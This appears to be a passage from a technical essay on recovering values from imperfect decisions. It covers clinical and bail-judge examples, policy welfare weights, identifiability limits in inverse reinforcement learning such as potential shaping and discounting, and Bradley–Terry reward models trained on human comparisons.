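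On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and only 0.04 to the distance that hearts travel, with each outcome rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more random questions. The weights predicted 80% of the choices, excluding answers of "too close to call", or 94% if a prediction also counts as correct when the two results differ by no more than 0.1 in estimated value.

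Most failures were therefore on close comparisons. People making mistakes near ties would produce this pattern, but so would slightly wrong weights. The algorithm's guaranteed precision doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the guarantee assumes error-free answers.

The comparisons were hypothetical, so no real policy had to be able to achieve the results shown. This lets a researcher vary outcomes separately even if they always move together in practice. But people may judge a described trade-off differently from how they decide actual cases, which is known as the description–experience gap. Robertson and colleagues avoid this gap by asking for decisions on individual cases, but they can then ask only about combinations of outcomes that real cases offer.

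## Consistent errors, and whose weights are recovered

In the logistic model, doctors' mistakes come from noise that favours neither outcome. Real doctors may also make mistakes that consistently favour one outcome, perhaps because one kind of harm is easier to picture or more likely to bring a complaint.

Take the doctor with β = 2 and w = 0.7, whose choices give coefficients of 1.4 on ΔY and 0.6 on ΔZ in Wang and Wang's model. Suppose that something other than the patient's interests adds a pull of 0.5 towards each unit of Z. The coefficients are now 1.4 and 1.1, so the observer calculates

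w = 1.4 / (1.4 + 1.1) = 0.56.

The sum of the coefficients also rises from 2.0 to 2.5, which makes the doctor look more careful. No one can detect the error from the records, because a doctor with β = 2.5, w = 0.56 and no pull would choose each option with the same probability as this one.

The doctor still does better than chance on most kinds of choice. In each row of the table, the first option is better under the true weight of 0.7.

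| Contrast (ΔY, ΔZ) | Right without the pull | Right with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 80% | 80% |
| (0, 1) | 65% | 75% |
| (1, −1) | 69% | 57% |
| (1, −2) | 55% | 31% |

If break-even weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the earlier comparison with maximum score, the doctor is right 64% of the time with or without the pull. The doctor is wrong more often than right only when the break-even weight lies between 0.56 and 0.70. The every-case assumption would rule out the pull, but the observer can't check that assumption in this range without knowing w.

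An intercept can absorb a habit like choosing lower doses, but it can't absorb this pull, which grows in proportion to ΔZ and so looks exactly like valuing Z.

### Many ways to explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π perfectly looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

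Every reward function R belongs to such a pair, because R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

When many explanations fit, a scientist would usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself:

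- The person ignores rewards, and every action has a reward of 0.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Whatever the person did has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Whatever the person did has a reward of −1, and everything else has a reward of 0.

Simplicity also can't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of the true reward function and add a step to the planner that reverses it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

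Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong every bias is. One of their examples is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A realistic planner would have to account for why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim that the true pair is much more complicated as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. The formal results depend on using a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign are short. But even if the conjecture is false, the true pair could at best be about as simple as the absurd ones.

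They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. "Better than random" is one such assumption.

### What the assumptions rule out

Suppose a person's behaviour earns more reward than random behaviour would. Reversing the sign of the reward function turns that gain into an equal loss, so a reward function and its opposite can't both satisfy this assumption. The assumption rules out people who pursue the opposite of their values. It also rules out a reward of 0 for everything, since all behaviour would then earn the same reward.

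The better-than-random assumption still allows the possibility that a person wanted exactly what they did, since they would then be perfectly successful. It also allows a planner that ignores rewards, paired with any reward function on which the behaviour happens to beat chance. The assumption leaves roughly half of all possible reward functions.

Luckett et al. and Wang and Wang rule out far more possible rewards by allowing only weights on measured outcomes. A doctor who prescribes a drug out of habit can't be interpreted as valuing the prescription itself. A reward of 0 for everything is impossible because the weights add up to 1, and opposite values are impossible because no weight is negative. The observer has to find only one number instead of a reward for every action in every situation.

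A smaller version of the reversal can still occur under this restriction. If every choice exchanges one unit of Y for one unit of Z, replacing a weight of 0.7 with 0.3 reverses every ranking, so the same choices could come from a good doctor with one weight or a bad doctor with the other. Assuming the doctor is "better than random" rules out one of the two weights. But it doesn't remove the pull towards Z, because the doctor beats chance overall whether w is 0.56 or 0.7.

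Whether 0.56 is a mistake depends on where the pull comes from. Suppose each unit of Z also spares the patient a stressful hospital visit, and nobody recorded this benefit. The pull then reflects something the patient values, and 1.1 is a fair measure of what a unit of Z is worth to them. If the pull comes from the doctor's fear of complaints instead, the right coefficient is 0.6. The choices are the same in both cases, so the observer has to decide what should count as a value.

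### Mistaken beliefs or unusual values

False beliefs can also produce a pull. A doctor who thinks treatments affect Z 1.83 times as much as they do, and has no other bias, would also have a coefficient of 1.1.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows when data can distinguish false beliefs from unusual values. One example is a bail judge who wants to avoid both releasing people who then fail to appear in court and detaining people who would have appeared. Let w be the weight on avoiding needless detention. As with Laidlaw and Russell's heart-attack doctor, the best rule uses a threshold, and the judge should detain a defendant if the risk of failing to appear is above w.

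Judges may know things about defendants that the data don't include. Still, if a judge follows this rule with accurate beliefs, the average risk must be at most w among the defendants they release and at least w among those they detain.

Suppose 40% of the defendants with a criminal record whom the judge releases fail to appear, so w must be at least 0.4. Suppose also that at most 30% of the defendants without a record whom the judge detains would have failed to appear, so w can be at most 0.3. No weight satisfies both conditions, whatever else the judge knew, so the judge must have misjudged the risks.

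This argument assumes that the judge applies the same w to both groups. Rambachan calls this an exclusion restriction, meaning that a criminal record may affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's values. Nobody observes how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released, so the analyst also needs an upper limit on that number. Without that limit, any choices could come from a judge with accurate beliefs and excellent private information. If every recorded characteristic can affect the judge's values, the choices are again consistent with accurate beliefs, as long as the limit is loose enough that the judge could have useful private information.

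New York City assigns judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Rambachan used this to set limits on the missing outcomes, and estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. But the test can't fully separate beliefs from values, because judges with accurate beliefs would also fail it if the exclusion restriction were false.

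The test also misses an error that applies equally to everyone. A judge with w = 0.4 who thinks every defendant is twice as risky as they are will detain anyone whose true risk is above 20%. An accurate judge with w = 0.2 would do the same. Rambachan's method can detect uneven mistakes, but it can't distinguish a steady exaggeration of risk from a lower w.

### What the doctor knows and the records leave out

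Private information can bias the estimate even if the doctor makes no mistakes. Suppose a group of patients look identical in the records, with an average heart-attack risk of 40%. The doctor has also seen each patient's blood test, which isn't in the records. The result is normal for 60% of the patients, whose risk is 10%, and abnormal for the other 40%, whose risk is 85%.

A doctor with w = 0.3 treats only the patients with abnormal results and makes the best choice for every patient. An observer who uses the recorded risk sees that most patients with a 40% risk went untreated and concludes that w is above 0.4.

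The doctor also looks incompetent to an observer who sees only the records. With w = 0.3 and a recorded risk of 40%, treating everyone appears to be the best choice, so the observer would say that the doctor was right only 40% of the time. A doctor with valuable extra information can therefore appear to do worse than a coin toss.

Rambachan's approach avoids the false conclusion if the observer later learns which patients had heart attacks. The average risk was 85% among treated patients and 10% among untreated ones, so w must be between 0.10 and 0.85. This range contains the true weight but is too wide to be much use.

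### Whose weights?

Luckett and colleagues interpret the recovered weights as the patients' own. If clinicians don't act purely in their patients' interests, the weights could reflect a mixture of what matters to the patient, the doctor and the hospital.

The radiation study doesn't settle the question, because its benchmark of 0.60 came from clinicians. Even a perfect match would have shown only that doctors followed the clinicians' stated values, and patients might have chosen a different number.

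Experts' values sometimes differ from patients'. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) describes Pathfinder, a diagnostic system for lymph-node biopsies, whose developers took its utilities from an expert. The expert's initial preferences differed significantly from a typical patient's, so the researchers asked the expert to set aside the considerations that caused the difference. They could do this because they were asking for preferences directly, but an observer who has only past decisions cannot.

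### A policy's weights and a household's weights

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, gave poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then worth about $20. Officials used a poverty score to rank households. A household could deserve a high rank because it would benefit more than others or because the policy favoured it, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, separate these explanations in two steps:

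1. Estimate how much the money would help each household. Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join the programme in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. By comparing the two groups, the researchers predict the effect on each household's consumption, its children's sick days and the school days they miss.
2. Use a logistic model of rankings to find the weights that make the actual ranking most probable. A household's score is its welfare weight multiplied by the total value of helping it. That total includes the weighted effects and a fixed value for receiving the money at all.

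This method needs an exclusion restriction too. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household can affect how much it benefits but not how much weight the policy gives it. Without such a restriction, welfare weights alone could explain the whole ranking, just as preferences alone could explain everything Armstrong and Mindermann's agent did.

The score gave indigenous households a priority 60.6 log points higher than otherwise similar households. (For small differences, a log point is about 1%.) But indigenous households also benefited more from the money. After accounting for this, the researchers estimate that indigenous households had a welfare weight 17.4 log points lower than other households, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 to 22.5. This difference becomes positive if the model uses consumption itself instead of its logarithm, or if it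 uses only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. The finding that larger benefits explain most of the priority is more robust.

The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret because households choose how to spend the money. Each weight measures the difference between the value implied by the policy and the value the household places on the same outcome, so it would be zero if the two agreed. The table sets the fixed value of receiving the money at 1. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, with the answers rescaled to be comparable.

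| Outcome | Implied by the policy (95% interval) | Residents' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Log of consumption per person | 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19) | 4.67 |
| Each missed school day | −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) | −1.19 |
| Each day a child is sick | −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) | −0.74 |

There is strong evidence that the policy did not simply defer to households (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³). The policy gave consumption more weight than households did. The evidence on schooling is much weaker, and the paper reports it inconsistently: the interval includes zero according to the text, but its upper end is −0.03 in the results table. Residents gave children's health more weight than they expected parents to, and more than the policy did. Households, the government and the public are all possible principals, and each has different weights.

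The policy's weights may not describe what any official believed. Officials designed the score to approximate whether a household's income was low, not to predict how much it would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues present their weights as values "consistent with observed allocation decisions". They also warn that if officials favoured needy households for reasons the data don't capture, and those households happened to gain more consumption, the estimated value placed on consumption could actually reflect concern for need.

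### Checks against known weights

To test whether a method recovers the right weights, researchers need to know the weights in advance. They can simulate doctors, but the simulated mistakes usually follow the same formula that the method assumes. Language models allow a somewhat harder test, because researchers can tell a model what to prioritise without controlling the mistakes it makes.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models instructions based on 23 sets of target weights. Each set specified the weights on money, inequality and the environment, and the weight on the model's own money relative to its partner's. The instructions described these priorities in words, not numbers. The models then played three games with a scripted partner, deciding how much to contribute to a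 public good, how much to pay to avoid a shared loss, and how heavily to use a shared resource.

Abels and colleagues estimated the weights together with several kinds of error by adding four features to the logistic model: occasional random choices, a tendency to repeat the previous action, discounting of future results, and failure to plan beyond the current round.

The correlation between target and estimated weights was 0.92 in the shared-loss game, 0.89 in the public-good game and 0.87 in the shared-resource game. These correlations are high partly because many targets were at the extremes. Estimates for the middle targets were less accurate:

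| What the weight applies to | Target | Average estimate across the games |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality (negative means seeking it) | −1 | −0.99 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| Inequality | 1 | 0.98 |
| Money | 0 | 0.09 |
| Money | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Money | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 |

An observer could tell which models gave weight only to money, but could barely distinguish a weight of one third from a weight of one half. The estimates also depended on the game. For models instructed to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

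These gaps don't necessarily mean that the method failed, because telling a model what to prioritise doesn't guarantee that it will. A model told to care only about the environment may still have pursued money in the shared-resource game. Alternatively, the method may have inferred the wrong weights from the model's choices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the model actually prioritised during the game.

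### Removing poor decisions first

Another approach is to discard bad decisions before estimating the weights. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from all the treatment records, then scored each record by how far its decisions fell short of the best available under that function. In their main analysis, they removed the worst-scoring half of the records and inferred the reward function again from the rest.

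Removing the records furthest from the consensus could help if a few doctors make unusual mistakes. But if most doctors share a bias, the first reward function will include it, and the filter will tend to remove the records of doctors who don't share it. Suppose most doctors choose as though w were 0.56, while a minority choose according to the patients' true weight of 0.7. The filter will push the estimate towards 0.56.

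Bovenzi and colleagues had no known reward function to check their results against. They report that the treatment rules learned after filtering earned more reward for patients with low blood pressure, but they inferred the reward function from the same doctors' decisions. Some of the sepsis results are hard to interpret as clinical goals. In the 25 patient states with the highest inferred reward, patients were breathing 97% oxygen on average before filtering and 100% after it. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and doctors give pure oxygen to people who are very ill.

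### Better predictions

The best reason to model errors alongside values is that doing so predicts choices better. Abels and colleagues tested their model on game scenarios they had not used to fit it. It predicted the language models' choices better than a version that fixed the weights at their target values and estimated only the errors, and on most measures better than a version that estimated the weights but assumed nearly perfect choices.

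The fitted models also usually predicted which action a language model would take in other games at least as well as a benchmark that knew the target weights and assumed the best possible play. This is useful evidence because an error specific to one game should make predictions worse in another.

Estimates from questionnaires carried over less well to the games. When the models had no instructions about priorities, their answers to one-off questions implied that they valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they put almost no weight on their partner's money. Predictive tests can reveal this kind of inconsistency, but they don't show which set of choices reflects a model's real priorities.

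Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares the problem with physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, a physicist can use either one. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but they may imply different things about what would be good for that person.

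The doctor with the pull towards Z is an example. Assuming β = 2.5 and w = 0.56 with no pull predicts the doctor's next prescription as accurately as assuming β = 2 and w = 0.7 with a pull of 0.5. But an analyst who wants to recommend treatments has to choose between these assumptions, because they lead to opposite recommendations for every patient whose break-even weight lies between 0.56 and 0.70.

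## Learning rewards from demonstrations

The medical methods cover single decisions, and the observer has to find only a few weights. Inverse reinforcement learning is usually harder, because the observer tries to infer a whole reward function from a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

They describe the setting as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value of an action a in state s is

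Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the demonstrator always picks the best action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that the observer then gets linear inequalities requiring each chosen action to be worth at least as much as each rejected one. These inequalities limit the possible rewards in the same way that a faultless doctor's choices limited w.

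A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequalities whatever the demonstrator does, so the inequalities alone can't identify the demonstrator's reward. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell favoured small rewards that still make the demonstrator's actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin. A real person's values needn't follow this convention.

### Adding mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes by using the logistic choice model. Here is their formula below Wang and Wang's, with β for choice precision in both:

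P(dose a) ∝ exp(β × [w·Q_Y(x, a) + (1 − w)·Q_Z(x, a)])

P(action a) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

Q* is the value of an action if the demonstrator makes the best possible choices from then on. In the medical formula, the observer estimates Q_Y and Q_Z from recorded outcomes, so only w and β are unknown. For the other formula, the observer has no recorded rewards. With 100 states, the observer has to find at least 100 numbers, and must guess them all before calculating Q*.

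Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior distribution over reward functions and update it after each observed action. They show that Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward given the observed actions and a prior that favours rewards near zero. More data usually makes the prior less important, but when two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, the choice between them depends only on the prior.

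*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the logistic formula to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a path's probability is proportional to exp(total reward). The paper illustrates the difference with a driver choosing among three equally good routes. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, and routes 1 and 2 separate later. The paper's model gives each route a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model gives route 3 a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two equally good turns.

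An observer who uses the wrong formula will therefore misjudge the driver's preferences. If the driver follows the action formula and the observer uses the path formula with β = 1, the observer will conclude that route 3 is better by log 2, or about 0.69.

The path formula also fails when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a case where the next state is completely random whatever the demonstrator does. If one state is worth 10 more than the others, the formula implies that a path with one visit to it is about 22,000 times as likely as a path with none, even though the demonstrator can't affect how often that state is reached.

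A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this error by modelling each action as a choice made with only the information available at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation. Maximum causal entropy is again a logistic model of actions, but the value of a state is (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q), summed over the available actions, instead of the value of the best action. A state with two equally good options is then worth log(2)/β more than a state with one. In the route example, this restores the equal probabilities.

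### One behaviour, two rewards

Suppose a doctor treats a broken ankle in two stages. The doctor first chooses between an operation and a cast, then between physiotherapy and rest. The discount factor is 0.9, and treatment ends after the second stage. The table gives two possible reward functions.

| Decision | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | −2 | 7 |
| Use a cast | 0 | 0 |
| Physiotherapy after the operation | 10 | 0 |
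| Rest after the operation | 5 | −5 |
| Physiotherapy after the cast | 6 | 6 |
| Rest after the cast | 4 | 4 |

Operating is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 under reward A and 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 under reward B. The cast is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 under both, and physiotherapy beats rest by the same amount under both. A logistic doctor would therefore choose each option with the same probability under A and B, for any β. Yet under A the operation is an unpleasant step towards a good recovery, while under B the operation is good in itself and the recovery is worth nothing.

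Reward B comes from reward A by potential shaping. We give each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Here Φ is 10 after the operation and 0 elsewhere. The bonus for reaching a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so the choice of actions doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published in 1999, proves that shaping never changes which policy is best. Apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe in every environment.

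*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in the maximum causal entropy model, an observer who knows the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that fits. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent probabilities, so ten numbers remain free.

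The ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes, because the same treatment is best under both A and B. Now suppose that at another hospital, half of the operations fail and those patients end up in a cast anyway. Under A, operating is worth −2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 5.2, so the cast is better. Under B, operating is worth 7 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6) = 9.7, so operating is better.

This result is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which covers a bonus for reaching the state after a successful operation. The table instead adds the bonus to the operation itself, even if it fails. If only successful operations earned the bonus, B would also value operating at 5.2. At the first hospital every operation succeeds, so no observer there could tell the two kinds of bonus apart.

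### What each kind of data can distinguish

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. The table gives the main results for unlimited data, excluding steps that can never occur.

| Data | Changes the observer can't detect |
|---|---|
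| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Logistic choices of actions, with either way of valuing the future | Potential shaping, and redistribution between possible next states |
| Error-free rankings of complete paths | At least rescaling, and shaping with equal potentials for all starting states |
| Logistic comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal potentials for all starting states |
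| Logistic comparisons of path fragments | None |

Redistribution means changing the rewards for different results of an action without changing their average. Suppose an operation succeeds half the time. A reward of 5 for either result has the same average as a reward of 100 for success and −90 for failure, so a doctor would make the same choices under both. If the success rate falls to 40%, the first average stays at 5 but the second falls to −14.

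Skalse and colleagues prove that this can make a learned reward useless in a new environment. If an action's possible results have different probabilities there, then for any number we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still cause problems, as the ankle example shows.

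If the environment stays the same, though, all the rewards that fit a logistic demonstrator's choices have the same best policy, so the observer can improve on the demonstrator without knowing which reward is correct.

### Known features with unknown weights

Like the medical researchers, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that they knew which factors mattered and had to learn only how much each one mattered. They described each driving route with 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and estimated a weight for each count.

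The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On trips not used to fit the model, the predicted route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a prediction based on expected travel time. The researchers expressed the weights in seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on interstates. This sets the scale of the weights, just as requiring medical weights to add up to 1 does.

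Measured features could remove the ambiguity in the ankle example too. Suppose the records give pain relief (Y) and mobility (Z) at each stage, and let F_Y and F_Z be their expected discounted totals after each first-stage choice. If the doctor correctly anticipates what will follow, the log-odds of operating are

βw·ΔF_Y + β(1 − w)·ΔF_Z,

where Δ again means the difference between the two options. This is the regression from Wang and Wang's model, with totals over the whole treatment in place of single outcomes. An observer can't turn reward A into reward B by changing w, unless the features happen to mimic the shaping.

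The contrasts still have to vary in different proportions. Interstates, for example, tend to be fast and wide, so it may be hard to separate the weights on road type, speed and number of lanes, even if the model predicts routes well.

Sometimes the structure of a problem leaves only one unknown. In Laidlaw and Russell's heart-attack example, a doctor has a cost for each of four cases: treating or not treating a patient who is or isn't having a heart attack. They show that only one combination of these costs affects decisions, so their method has to estimate only one number.

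### Seeing the same values in different environments

Another approach leaves the reward function unrestricted but uses behaviour from more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough.

In the ankle example, the choices of a second doctor with γ = 0.4 would distinguish A from B. For this doctor, the cast is worth 2.4 under both. Operating is worth 2 under A, so the doctor would usually use a cast, but 7 under B, so the doctor would nearly always operate.

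A second doctor with γ = 0.89 would be much less useful. With β = 1, this doctor would operate on 82.6% of patients under A and 84.0% under B, so the observer would need roughly 3,000 decisions to tell A from B with reasonable confidence. The medical methods have a similar problem when contrasts are in almost the same proportion.

Different discount factors don't always identify the whole reward. If we add the same amount to all four second-stage rewards, neither doctor's behaviour changes, because every patient goes through the second stage once. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test. The observer solves a system of linear equations for the value of each of the n states in both environments, which gives 2n unknowns. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant only if the matrix of this system has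 rank 2n − 1.

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. Their method first finds the best state through a knockout tournament. Each experiment pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the demonstrator stay in one state of each pair or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for each remaining state, the observer offers the demonstrator a choice between staying there and gambling between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent, and those odds show where the state's reward lies between the two extremes.

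Since each experiment can test many states at once, about 20 experiments would be enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the reward range. But the demonstrator must never make a mistake, and few observers can change the environment so freely.

Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misestimated the value of at least one square by more than 5.

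A deadline can also help, because the last decision before it depends only on immediate rewards and any known final payoff. An observer can infer the immediate rewards from that decision, then use earlier choices in the same state to infer how much the future adds. Kim and colleagues study this case for actions with deterministic results and a single starting state. They prove that an observer of logistic behaviour can recover the total reward of every path up to a constant, and can work out the reward for each step if the paths are varied enough. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random results.

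All these methods assume that the reward function stays the same across environments or over time. Like Rambachan's assumption that a criminal record doesn't affect a judge's values, this assumption about the demonstrator may be impossible to confirm from behaviour alone.

### How errors compound over a sequence

In the radiation study, the outcome regressions predicted a patient's results from the dose, so they already included the average effect of whatever care followed. An observer who uses Q* instead has to assume that the demonstrator expects to make perfect decisions later.

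Suppose an operation has a benefit of 10, but only if the doctor makes the right decision at each of ten later visits. A doctor who is right 95% of the time at each visit will succeed in about 60% of cases. A doctor who allows for this will value the operation at about 6. An observer who assumes the later decisions will be perfect will wrongly conclude from the doctor's choices that success itself is worth only 6.

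A wrong discount factor also causes larger errors over longer sequences. Suppose Y arrives immediately and Z after a delay, and each has a true weight of 0.5. The doctor discounts with γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes γ = 0.95.

| Visits before Z arrives | Weight on Y that the observer infers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.75 |

If the delay is the same for every decision, the observer's model fits the data perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error however much data they collect. But when the delay varies, the inferred weight varies with it, and the observer can take that as a sign that the model is wrong.

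Even if we know exactly how impatient the demonstrator is, their behaviour may not reveal which policy is best for a more patient principal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves this for logistic demonstrators in a wide class of problems that end after a limited number of steps. If the demonstrator discounts the next step by a factor other than the principal's γ, then for every reward function there is another that fits the behaviour equally well but has a different best policy under γ.

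The ankle example shows how this can happen. Suppose the doctor discounts the second stage by 0.5, while the patient would discount it by 0.9. Compare reward A with a reward C that gives 0.5 for operating, 5 for physiotherapy after the operation and 0 for rest after it, with the cast rewards unchanged. The doctor values both the operation and the cast at 3 under either reward, so we can't tell from the records whether A or C is correct. For the patient, the operation is worth 7 under A but only 5 under C, while the cast is worth 5.4. The patient should have the operation if A is correct and the cast if C is.

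Some errors in the model matter less. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two simulated demonstrators that didn't follow the logistic formula. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method still recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrongly assuming logistic errors could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. An error in the model probably does serious harm only if it pushes the estimates in a consistent direction, as the wrong discount factor does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely match the standard models and that their own results assume the model is correct.

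### Which medical conditions have counterparts

| Condition in the medical methods | Counterpart when learning rewards from demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Choices are better than random | The same assumption about β |
| Mistakes follow a known formula | The same, but the formula must also describe how the demonstrator anticipates the future |
| Contrasts vary in different proportions | Environments, discount factors or times to a deadline vary enough |
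| Every option has some chance of being chosen | Every action occurs often enough in every state to show where it leads |
| No unmeasured confounding | The recorded state includes everything that affects both the choice and what happens next |
| The records contain every outcome that matters | None, unless the observer knows the relevant features |
| The weights add up to 1 | None, unless the observer fixes a scale in some other way |

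Because of the last two conditions, "better than random" matters less in the medical methods than it does here. Wang and Wang's proof works even if β is negative, but with an unrestricted reward function, the observer can rule out the exact opposite of the demonstrator's values only by assuming that the demonstrator is competent.

Inverse reinforcement learning can allow for differences between patients by including their characteristics in the state on which the reward depends. Wang and Wang criticise the method for assuming a fixed reward function that can't reflect each patient's preferences, but the greater difficulty is that each additional characteristic gives the observer more unknown rewards to identify.

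Luckett and colleagues' simpler condition, being right more than half the time in every kind of case, only partly carries over to learning rewards. An observer of the ankle doctor could use it to recommend treatments at the same hospital without mistakes, but still wouldn't know whether to operate at the hospital where half the operations fail.

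## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Unlike the ankle doctor, an annotator who reads two complete answers doesn't have to plan ahead. Developers therefore don't need a discount factor or a theory of how the annotator foresees later decisions, but they still need a rule that turns choices into scores. They typically use the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic choice model for two options.

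### Which scores the choices can fix

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The model applies the function σ to the gap between two scores to predict the annotator's choice, and each comparison adds a loss of

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

and developers adjust the network to make the average loss small. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

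The choices determine only the differences between scores. Since annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, we can even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code. We can't tell from such data whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good program.

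These constants don't affect which answer is best for a given prompt. Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that they also cancel when developers train a language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. To measure an answer's value in absolute terms, developers have to collect something besides comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds data on whether each answer, taken alone, clears two fixed levels of quality. It assumes that opinions of an answer follow a normal distribution. If the levels are 0 and 1, and 84% of opinions clear the first and 50% clear the second, the answer has an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

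Unlike Wang and Wang's model, a reward model also combines choice precision (β) with value in its scores. If the annotators' log-odds are β times the true gap in value, the network learns β times the gap. A true gap of 0.5 with β = 2 and a true gap of 2 with β = 0.5 both produce a score gap of 1.

If annotators judge all prompts with the same precision β, then β only rescales the learned reward. But suppose they judge code with β = 2 and poetry with β = 0.5. An improvement worth 1 point in either field then raises the learned reward by 2 points in code and 0.5 in poetry. With a drift penalty of strength 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(2) ≈ 7.4 for code but only exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6 for poetry. The system will improve more where annotators are more precise, whether or not users care more about that field.

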